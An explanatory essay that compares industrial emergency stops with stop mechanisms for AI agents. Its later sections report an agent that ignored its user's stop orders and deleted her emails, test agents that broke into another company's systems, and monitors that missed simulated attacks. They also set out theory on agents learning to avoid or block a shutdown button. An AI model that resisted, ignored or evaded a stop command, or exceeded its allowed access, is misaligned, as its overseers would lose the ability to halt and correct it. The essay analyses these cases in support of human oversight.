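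Passengers who pull the alarm can't see what the driver has decided. In 2013 a motor fault filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track from the ends of the carriages. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response" and saw no staff. In 2023, at Clapham Common, a train stood with two of its six cars in the tunnel, and around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves.

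Both incidents show that passengers who get no answer may act on their own, and climbing onto an electrified track can be more dangerous than staying on the train. Both trains were at stations, so neither incident tests the rule that lets a driver carry on to the next station. But passengers on a train that keeps moving have even more reason to think nobody has heard them, so the driver needs to answer at once, even if braking can wait.

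### Chemical plants and sensor voting

An abrupt stop can be more dangerous in a chemical plant than in a tunnel, because it can set off the accident it was meant to prevent. Suppose a reaction in a tank of 10 tonnes of liquid gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, which a cooling circuit carries away. Cutting all the power stops the cooling pump, but the reaction continues. If the liquid takes 2 kilojoules per kilogram to warm by one degree, it starts warming by 1.5°C a minute. Many reactions run about twice as fast for every 10°C rise, so the heating accelerates. In this simplified case, the temperature runs out of control in less than ten minutes.

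A safe shutdown would close the feed valve first, keep the coolant and the stirrer running until the reaction dies down, and only then switch off the pumps. This resembles a category 1 stop, which also keeps power on to bring the machine to rest, but the shutdown can take hours. American rules leave emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who must carry it out "in a safe and timely manner".

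According to Perez, plants have several layers of protection, from an operator's response to an alarm, through an automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. The automatic layer is the safety instrumented system, which the international standard IEC 61511 covers. Its sensors, logic unit and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit.

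A needless shutdown costs production and requires a risky restart, so designers don't want one faulty sensor to be able to cause it. They often install three sensors and shut the plant down only if at least two show danger, an arrangement called "two out of three" voting. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real rise in pressure and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm over some period, and that the sensors fail independently. The chance that at least two miss the rise is then about 0.03%, and so is the chance that at least two give a false alarm.

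| Sensors that must show danger | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| the only one | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| both of two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| two out of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 3,400 |

With two sensors, the designer can reduce either missed stops or false stops, but the other error roughly doubles. Two-out-of-three voting makes both errors about 34 times rarer than with a single sensor. It also lets a technician take one sensor out for testing while the other two keep monitoring.

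The arrangement in the third row resembles a filter on an emergency stop button, because a second sensor must confirm the first before the system shuts down. It prevents nearly all needless shutdowns but misses twice as many real dangers as a single sensor.

Like the figures for the paired contactors, these assume that the sensors fail independently. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a blockage in a shared pipe, the chance that the system misses a real danger rises from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 1,300.

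The vote takes a fraction of a second, and designers can calculate how much delay the plant can tolerate. Suppose the pressure in a vessel can rise by 0.2 bar per second, the shutdown starts at 12 bar, and the vessel becomes unsafe at 18 bar. The system then has 30 seconds to stop the rise. If the sensors and logic need 2 seconds and the valve needs 8 seconds to close, the designer could require the high reading to last 3 more seconds, to rule out a brief disturbance, and still have 17 seconds to spare.

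The vote applies only to the sensors. IEC 61511 normally calls for a manual way to operate the shutdown valves, such as a push-button, that doesn't depend on the logic unit. An operator who smells gas can therefore shut the plant down even when all three sensors read normal. The valves still move to the positions the designer chose in advance.

Like the conveyor's stop circuit, most plants shut down if they lose power or a signal, although Perez notes that this is industry practice and not a requirement of the standard. This default helped in 2017, when attackers planted malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant to reprogram its safety controllers. Investigators found it only because the controllers entered a safe state by accident and shut the plant down.

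### The three-second ignition button

A driver with an ordinary ignition key can turn the key to switch off the engine. The 2007 Lexus ES 350 had a button instead, and while the car was moving, the driver had to hold it down for three seconds. A shorter press did not stop the engine. The delay presumably kept drivers from switching off the engine by accident, which is dangerous on a motorway.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tested the Lexus ES-350 after drivers reported that it had accelerated by itself. Its report, *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration*, concluded that a loose rubber floor mat could easily trap the accelerator pedal. With the throttle stuck open, the brakes lost most of their power assistance. Stopping the car took more than 150 pounds of force on the brake pedal instead of 30, and the stopping distance grew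 from less than 200 feet (61 metres) to more than 1,000 feet (305 metres).

Drivers in this position needed the button, but many didn't know how it worked. The owner's manual mentioned that it could turn off the engine but didn't mention the three-second hold. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007), which closed the investigation, noted that some drivers had pressed the button without knowing that they had to hold it. Toyota recalled the mats and agreed to write to an estimated 750,000 owners to explain the problem and what to do if the pedal stuck.

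On 28 August 2009, a dealer in El Cajon, California, lent a Lexus ES 350 to Mark Saylor, an officer of the California Highway Patrol. That evening the car ran out of control on a freeway near San Diego, hit another car at the junction where the freeway ended, and caught fire. Saylor, his wife, their daughter and his brother-in-law died. In a 50-second emergency call, the brother-in-law said that the accelerator was stuck, that there were "no brakes" and that they were going 120 miles per hour. The dispatcher asked whether they could turn the car off but got no answer.

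According to the Los Angeles Times article *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*, the car would have covered 528 feet (161 metres) during the three-second hold. The newspaper also pointed out that a driver who didn't know to hold the button might press it repeatedly. People in a panic tend to jab at a button this way, and the engine would keep running because no single press would last long enough.

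Investigators found that a mat trapping the pedal may have contributed to the crash (Taylor, 2012), but they did not establish that the button played a part. A sheriff's sergeant did not know whether Saylor had tried to switch off the engine or shift to neutral, and Toyota's technicians in Los Angeles could not retrieve any data from the car's recorder. The emergency call alone lasted long enough for sixteen three-second holds, so if the button did contribute, not knowing about the hold was probably a bigger obstacle than the delay itself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *More On Runaway Luxury Cars*, the user's manual stated the three-second rule by then, but the dashboard did not. Someone who has borrowed a car for the day is unlikely to have read the manual.

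The regulator responded in December 2011 with a proposed rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011). A driver would have to hold the button for at least half a second, and the engine would have to shut down within one second of the first push, whether or not the car was moving. At 120 miles per hour, a car covers 176 feet (54 metres) in one second. The half-second hold would filter out accidental touches, and it is close enough to an ordinary firm press that most drivers would probably succeed without instructions. But a driver who jabbed at the button for a fifth of a second at a time could still fail to stop the engine.

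In a separate proposal, NHTSA argued for brake-throttle override, which reduces engine power when the driver presses the brake, even if the accelerator is stuck. The tests on the Lexus had already shown that this could work. When the car's stability control activated, it closed the throttle regardless of the accelerator, and the brakes regained much of their strength. Drivers of a runaway car already press the brake, so they wouldn't have to learn anything new.

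### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. It had delayed a stop signal that came from its own software, not from a person. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data.

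The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. It never predicted that she would walk into the car's path, and it did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show.

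The car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 miles per hour during the one-second pause and covered roughly 61 feet (18.7 metres), leaving less than 4 metres before the point of impact. The software then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

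Uber had also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, which added to the problem caused by the pause. The table gives estimates of what would have happened with different choices, for a car with 22.3 metres left when it identified the emergency.

| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| what happened | 39 mph |
| at once, within Uber's limits at the time | about 35 mph |
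| at once, with the faster build-up Uber allowed after the crash | about 23 mph |
| at once, with the car's full braking power | 0 (it stops about 1.6 metres short) |
| after the one-second pause, with full braking power | about 36 mph |

Removing the pause alone would have made little difference, because the braking would have built up too slowly. But with the pause in place, even full braking would have come too late. The estimates for full braking are somewhat optimistic, because real brakes need a few tenths of a second to take full effect. But the woman was still walking, and a slower car might have given her time to get out of its path.

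Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's design switched Volvo's system off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

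Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those crashes to needless braking, but a car that brakes hard for no visible reason is more likely to be rear-ended.

After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in steps and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the pause had been less necessary than it thought. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, and had changed other parts of the software too. Its result doesn't show how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 miles per hour.

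The delay applied only to the software's own signals. If the operator had braked, steered or pushed down the red knob on the console, the automated driving system would have disengaged immediately. In this respect the car followed the override rule. The crash shows what can happen when designers delay a machine's signal and rely on a person to respond in the meantime, but it isn't evidence about the effect of delaying a human stop command. The operator couldn't overrule the delay because she didn't know about it, and even an attentive driver would have needed most of that second to react.

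### When a delay is defensible

The following table compares the four systems.

| System | Who or what decides | Delay | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| passenger alarm between stations | the driver | about 10 seconds to respond, then until the train reaches a safe place | the train brakes |
| process plant | a sensor vote, then a sequence fixed by the designer | usually seconds to start, up to hours to finish | loss of power or signal usually causes a shutdown |
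| Lexus ignition button | a timer | 3 seconds of continuous pressure | the engine keeps running |
| Uber test vehicle | the driving software | 1 second | an alert and a gradual slowdown |

A delay seems easiest to defend if stopping is dangerous, a person can override the delay, and the system stops if nobody acts. The train and the plant broadly meet all three conditions, while the Lexus and the Uber vehicle each fail at least one.

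All four designs had some reason to avoid a needless stop, so the first condition does not separate the good ones from the bad. But the danger of stopping varies greatly. A train stopped in a smoky tunnel can endanger hundreds of people, and by the filter arithmetic, that much danger justifies tolerating more errors from the filter. An engine that cuts out at speed is also dangerous, but hardly more so than one stuck at full throttle.

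A train driver can override the system either by braking before the ten seconds are up or by cancelling the braking, which prolongs the delay. For safety, the power to stop sooner matters more, and a plant operator with a push-button has it too. The Lexus driver did not, because the timer applied to the driver's own press of the button and no one else could press it. The Uber operator could have braked sooner, but she had no warning that she needed to.

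The Tempe crash is also evidence against relying too heavily on human override. For about a third of the time the car was moving, the operator was looking down towards the console where she had put her phone. Uber had moved from two operators per vehicle to one the previous autumn. An override is much less useful when the person holding it has nothing to do but wait. The Uber operator had to stay ready through long stretches in which nothing happened, whereas a train driver is already busy driving when the alarm sounds.

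The third condition protects against this weakness because the system can stop without anyone being attentive. However, it only helps if the stopped state is safe. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. Firefighters who came to put out a fire in the lead locomotive shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Everyone who dealt with the train that night thought they were leaving it stopped, but the air pressure slowly leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

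A fourth condition from this comparison is that the delay has to produce useful information or a safer way of stopping. A train driver knows where the tunnel ends, which a passenger probably doesn't. Two more sensors can show that the first one is faulty. The Lexus timer showed only whether the driver's finger was still on the button. Uber's software did use its one-second delay to check the hazard, but by the end of that second the car had covered more than four-fifths of the remaining distance.

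Four systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and accidents are easier to find than successful delays because nobody writes an accident report when a driver takes a smoking train safely to the next platform. Stronger evidence would come from counting the alarms that drivers deferred and how many of those decisions left passengers worse off.

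## How stop rules for AI agents compare with the emergency stop

The three-second hold on the Lexus button was deliberate, but a stop command to an AI agent can fail without anybody having planned it. AI agents act through tools, accounts or machines with limited human supervision. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email inbox and suggest what to delete or archive, and told it to confirm before acting. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, which reproduces her post of 23 February, the agent began deleting messages instead. She sent an order to stop from her phone, but the agent kept deleting.

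Fortune (2026) also quotes her as writing, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." So she ran to her Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Her thread included screenshots of the stop orders (Krebs on Security, 2026).

Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room for more. That could explain why the agent lost her instruction to ask first, but it doesn't obviously explain why it ignored her stop commands, which she sent later. Perhaps the program held new messages back until it had finished what it was doing. Compaction is a user's best guess, and screenshots can't confirm it.

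Whatever the cause, the stop command was a chat message, so it had to pass through the program it was supposed to stop. At the computer, she could presumably end the program without the agent's cooperation.

### Two ways to exempt a stop command

A stop command can be exempt from an agent's own judgment in two ways, and each needs its own argument.

Engineers can build a stop channel outside the model, the trained network that selects the agent's next action. For example, the operating system can end the agent's program, or the email provider can refuse its requests. Neither method relies on the model to process a stop command or act on it.

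Developers can instead train or instruct the model to obey a stop command. The model processes the command as text, and the agent halts without checking whether the person meant it.

The emergency stop is a close precedent for the outside channel, since a conveyor's production program can't block it either. The main reason for this design applies to AI agents too, because the agent may be the part that has failed. TechTarget, in a trade article that likens AI kill switches to the red buttons on factory machines, also recommends keeping the switch outside the model's "reasoning loop", arguing that an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. That claim is too strong, and the design doesn't depend on it. Yue's agent may have had no tendency to avoid being stopped, since a queue of unread messages would have had the same effect.

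The emergency stop is only an indirect precedent for training AI agents to obey stop commands. ISO's rules keep the production software out of the circuit, so they never rely on that software to comply. The reasoning about who should weigh the consequences still applies to AI agents. Under clause 4.1.1.6, the person who presses the button doesn't have to weigh them, and a model that works out whether the user really means "stop" acts like a filter between the button and the motor.

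The earlier formula for such a filter applies here too. Suppose half of all stop commands to an email agent are mistaken, a needless stop wastes one minute of work, and ignoring a real one leads to 500 minutes of restoring messages. If the model recognises 95% of the mistaken commands, using its judgment saves time overall only if it wrongly overrides fewer than about 0.19% of the real ones, or 1 in 530. These figures are invented, and an agent running a hospital's drug orders would need very different ones. The model can avoid this risk by halting first and then asking whether the stop was intended. Asking does harm only if the agent keeps working while it waits for the answer.

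A stop rule for an AI agent requires someone or something to decide what counts as a stop command. Pressing an emergency stop button has one meaning, but "stop emailing Ben" ends only a single task, and the word "stop" in a message the agent is sorting isn't addressed to it. If the model interprets these cases, stopping it depends partly on its own judgment. A designer can avoid this by reserving a fixed command that the surrounding program acts on before the model reads anything, so the stop works from outside the model instead of relying on its trained obedience.

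A stop carried out by the model and a stop enforced from outside it work well together. The model usually has information about the agent's current step that the operating system lacks, so the model can finish or undo that step, much as a drive brakes a drum. A timer outside the model can end the program if that takes too long.

### Feature by feature

The table sets the main features of an emergency stop against what an agent system can offer.

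| Feature | Emergency stop | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| single action | one press, by anybody within reach | one button on a dashboard, usually only for people with a login |
| constant availability | works in every operating mode; a broken wire stops the machine | depends on a network, unless the agent locks when it loses contact |
| priority | the production program can't block it | ending processes and revoking credentials bypass the model; a chat message doesn't |
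| immediate cut or time-limited wind-down | power off at once, or braking and then power off | end the process at once, or allow a few seconds to finish or undo a step first |
| latching | the button stays in | credentials stay revoked, and the job queue stays empty or frozen |
| human reset | release by hand, then a separate start | an operator restores access, then starts the agent separately |
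| span of control | the machines that a given device stops | one request, session, agent or account, but not actions already completed |

Software engineers already have something like a category 1 stop. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, by default asks a program to finish, waits up to 30 seconds and then ends it by force. A program can ignore the request but not the forced ending. The wait can give an agent that has debited one account time to credit the other. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, a proposal from an industry group, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley warn that an abrupt halt can leave physical systems in "undefined or unsafe states". They want agents to hand over to simpler control modes, which is reasonable for a pump or a power grid but adds little for an agent that drafts reports.

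An emergency stop latches, meaning it stays engaged until someone resets it, and this is harder to achieve in software than on a factory floor. Kubernetes typically replaces a program that has ended, because it is designed to keep a set number of copies running. If an operator ends an agent without setting that number to zero, a new copy may start within seconds and take the next job from the queue, as if a conveyor's stop button had released itself. Freezing the queue is usually better than emptying it, since investigators may need to see what the agent was about to do.

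Revoking credentials can also take effect late. Many services give an agent an access token, a digital pass with an expiry time, and some accept the token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. An agent that deletes five messages a second could delete 18,000 more with a token that has an hour left. Tokens that last five minutes would limit it to 1,500. A service that checks every request against a list of cancelled tokens would stop the agent almost at once, but the check adds work to each request.

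TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if the kill switch software loses its network connection. A crane does the same when it loses its radio signal. In both cases, every lost connection halts some useful work.

Of the emergency stop's features, span of control has the weakest equivalent in AI agents. Perez lists six sites where somebody can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. Different firms often control these sites. If the provider stops the model from answering, the agent's program keeps running with the instructions it already has. If the deployer, the organisation using the agent, cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Halting the agent at any of the six sites does not recall an email it has sent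 or reverse a payment it has made.

### A stop that a company can buy

MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This control works from outside the agent, and the operator chooses how much to stop. The block stays in place after the operator triggers it, much as an emergency stop button stays latched after it is pressed.

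The company says that the order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Buyers would have to test this seller's claim on their own systems. The product can block only the credentials it controls. If an employee has pasted a personal password into the agent's instructions, the agent might still have access, just as a machine can keep running on a second power supply that nobody wired through the emergency stop.

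Because agents can be stopped over many different spans, an operator in an emergency has to decide whether the trouble lies in one session or in the whole account. TechTarget advises a limited response to minor faults to avoid disrupting everything else. On a factory floor, the designer settles the span in advance. A sensible default for an agent would be to stop too much and let the operator restore the unaffected parts afterwards, provided that stopping them creates no danger.

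### What developers want their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, including when they are being stopped. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to voice disagreement and to decline work it considers seriously unethical, but not to resist shutdown or retraining through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic generally wants this to hold even when Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it, in which case Claude should stop helping and become passive.

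Claude may therefore judge whether to help, but it may not use that judgment as a reason to resist a shutdown. This nearly removes the stop from the model's judgment, although a rule against resisting is narrower than a rule to halt on command. For example, an agent that keeps deleting emails because it hasn't yet processed the word "stop" has failed to halt, but it hasn't resisted.

The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from treating their own survival as a goal. For long tasks, it also calls for an agreed scope of autonomy with a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the model must stop, release the resources it was using and ask for approval before starting again. The timer resembles the one that ends a category 1 stop, and the need for approval resembles a manual reset. But a drive's timer cuts the torque even if the drive has failed to slow the motor. Unless other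 software enforces the model's timer, the stop depends on the model obeying it.

Both documents state what the developers intend and do not measure what the models do. The developers' formal safety frameworks add little. Perez compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that they provide for delaying or withholding development or deployment, but not for halting a model already running.

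OpenAI changed its internal procedure after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios describes an AI monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is to stop, as with a train's passenger alarm, but the wait is 180 times as long as the driver's ten seconds. OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, a 30-minute wait would have been short enough to pause the agents in time.

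Any arrangement of this kind depends on the monitor detecting the misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested its own monitoring, again according to Axios, the monitor missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught eight in all ten. The company had designed the attacks for the test, so the detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour could be higher. Still, a person who sees an agent doing damage needs a way to stop it without waiting for the monitor, just as a chemical plant operator needs a way to stop the plant when all three sensors read normal.

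### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a stop rule for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), providers must let the people assigned to oversee a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". High-risk systems include those used to select staff and those that control access to essential services.

The clause is short compared with ISO 13850. The Act does not define a safe state, and Perez notes that it also does not specify what must happen before the system resumes. It has no rule on latching or on a separate start. The closest it comes to an override rule is recital 73, part of its explanatory preamble, which mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The Act gives the power to stop to assigned overseers, whereas anyone may press the button on a conveyor. Article 26(5)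 separately requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow its instructions.

None of this applies yet to high-risk systems, because lawmakers postponed the requirements shortly before the original date of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) reports that the technical standards weren't finished and that industry widely regarded the old date as unworkable.

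Machinery was part of a harder dispute over which products the AI Act should cover. Caroli reports that the European Parliament wanted to exclude all regulated products, including toys and medical devices, because other laws already covered them. The final text instead applies the Act's requirements for machines through the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need two separate conformity assessments. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to carry the requirements over into that regulation.

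Article 14 of the AI Act, which contains the stop-button clause, is among the requirements to be carried over, so that clause should end up, in some form, in the same annex as the clause on emergency stops. A warehouse robot that learns its routes might then need a way to interrupt its software as well as a red button that cuts its power, or the Commission could decide that one device satisfies both clauses. Until then, the robot's maker must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules, including the one on correcting self-evolving machines.

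South Korea's rule is older, and its trigger is closer to that of an emergency stop. Under Article 60 of its 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" of an intelligent service if it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to, so it can weigh the request, whereas a machine's controls may not override an emergency stop. The Act also doesn't require companies to have a working shutdown mechanism, since the minister may only recommend the protective measures. A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

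The United States has no federal law of this kind. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system whose development needed more than $100 million worth of computing power. They would have to be able to do four things:

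- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and any interference with a lawful shutdown instruction outside structured testing. An agent that disabled its own off switch could therefore trigger an order before it hurt anyone.

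Under the bill, a company must obey a stop order first and contest it afterward, just as a fine for misusing an alarm comes only after the alarm has been used. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. The company must also preserve its operating records and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Factory rules have no close counterpart to this requirement, since an emergency stop on a conveyor rarely destroys evidence.

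Unlike an emergency stop, the bill's shutdown power applies only after an incident has occurred, although Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill also has no reset rule. Apart from the appeal, it doesn't specify how an order ends or what the company must show before the system runs again. The bill is still a proposal, and Moran is its only cosponsor.

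### Perez's count of laws and incidents

To see how common stop rules are, Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, a Californian law and a Vietnamese one. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law cover stopping the system itself while it operates. The others mostly apply to a service or its use. In California, for example, a provider must revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the system's labelling of AI-generated content, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

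Perez chose the forty himself and says the list is probably not exhaustive. He left out laws on older activities that AI has moved into, such as vehicle codes. The Machinery Regulation isn't on his list either, so the count understates the protection around a learning machine in a European factory. The figure of seven is fairer for an agent that works only through software.

Perez also studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified every incident, and Perez settled their disagreements by fixed rules or his own judgment. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, no person or mechanism stopped the system while it was doing harm.

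The four-in-five figure is not a failure rate for stop buttons, because many of the incidents involve deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, where there may be no single moment at which someone could have pressed anything. If a company withdrew a system after the harm was complete, Perez didn't count it as a stop. The database also overrepresents failures, because an agent halted in time rarely makes the news.

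The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. Under his rules, doubtful cases counted as stops. Counting them as non-stops would raise the no-stop share to about 86%.

Institutions such as companies, regulators and courts made 209 of the 241 stops. The other 32, in which a technical mechanism stopped the system in real time, are the closest to an interlock or an emergency stop.

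In 506 of the 632 cases where a stop was possible but missing, the gap was legal authority. This result depends partly on a coding rule that classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps. For systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the gap in 30 of 35 cases was instead the technical means to stop them. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so there is still little incident evidence about agents like the one in Yue's inbox.

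## Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Few incidents are on record, so most of what researchers know about how agents respond to a stop comes from theory and experiments. This work shows several differences between an agent and a press. They affect a stop channel outside the model in different ways than they affect a model trained to obey.

### An agent can act before anybody presses

A press cannot anticipate its emergency stop. Its controller detects the stop, if at all, only after the power has gone, and its program does not depend on whether someone is about to push the button. But an AI agent might read in an email that its operator plans to shut it down, and that information can change what it does next.

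*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how a program could start avoiding interruptions through learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earned the most. If an interruption reduces its reward, the program may learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the button, according to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

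Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for each trip through a short aisle and 6 points for a longer route. People often work in the short aisle, so on half the trips through it an operator takes over and parks the robot, which then earns nothing. The short aisle therefore averages 5 points a trip, and the robot learns to take the longer route. This detour is harmless, but the robot would have the same incentive to take any other action that made interruptions rarer.

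*Safely Interruptible Agents* treats an interruption as an action that the operator forces on the robot, which keeps it out of what the robot learns. Q-learning, a common learning method, rates a step by the best action available next, whatever the robot then does. The best action in the short aisle is to drive on, so the aisle keeps its 10 points. Another method, Sarsa, rates a step by the action that actually follows, including the forced parking, and so values the aisle at 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa can easily be made so. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, defines the goal as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. If the operator interrupts every time, however, the robot cannot learn what the aisle is worth.

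*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that a designer can make any policy interruptible by overriding its actions, but that doing so may change what the agent learns. The paper's result covers only learning from past interruptions, but an agent that plans ahead can work out the value of avoiding a stop it has never experienced.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the conditions for the central theorem. Roughly, the agent has consistent preferences,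 plans ahead, and cares only about results, not about whether it tampers with the button to get them.

For example, an agent might value a finished job at 100 and a job cut short at 0, with a 10% chance that somebody will press the button. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 90. If blocking it cuts the chance of a press to 1%, blocking is worth 99, or 94 if it carries a penalty of 5. If a designer tries to fix this by giving the agent a reward of 120 for being stopped, the agent does best by pressing the button itself. The agent has a reason to interfere unless it values the two outcomes equally.

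A penalty for blocking the button has a similar weakness, because a job worth 2,000 outweighs a penalty of 1,000. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Alessio Benavoli and colleagues prove, as Perez summarises it, that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. They conclude that the designer must give the stop command absolute priority over every other objective. This is very close to ISO's override rule, but a machine builder gets that priority from wiring that an inspector can trace. The designer of an AI agent has to build it into the agent's preferences, which nobody can yet check in a comparable way.

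Thornley and others instead trained simple agents in grid-based test games to show no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that such agents would do less useful work. Given a choice between stopping at noon with 2 reports and continuing until evening to finish with 10, an indifferent agent would choose each half the time and average 6.

Thorstad also disputes how much Thornley's theorem shows about agents that people have asked to stop. A shutdown request is evidence that somebody has seen a danger, so an agent that cares what people want, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to comply. However, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives cases in which refusing is still the better choice because neither side sees everything. Thorstad's reply is reasonable, but it depends on the agent caring what people want, which may be what has gone wrong when somebody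 tries to stop it.

These results count mainly against relying on a trained model's obedience, since that obedience has to hold even when it conflicts with the model's other goals. An outside channel, such as revoking credentials, does not depend on the model's preferences, but it is vulnerable earlier, while a person is still deciding whether to use it. *Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model of shutdown in which the agent makes one decision before the human acts and one after. An outside channel makes the later decision harmless but does not affect the earlier one.

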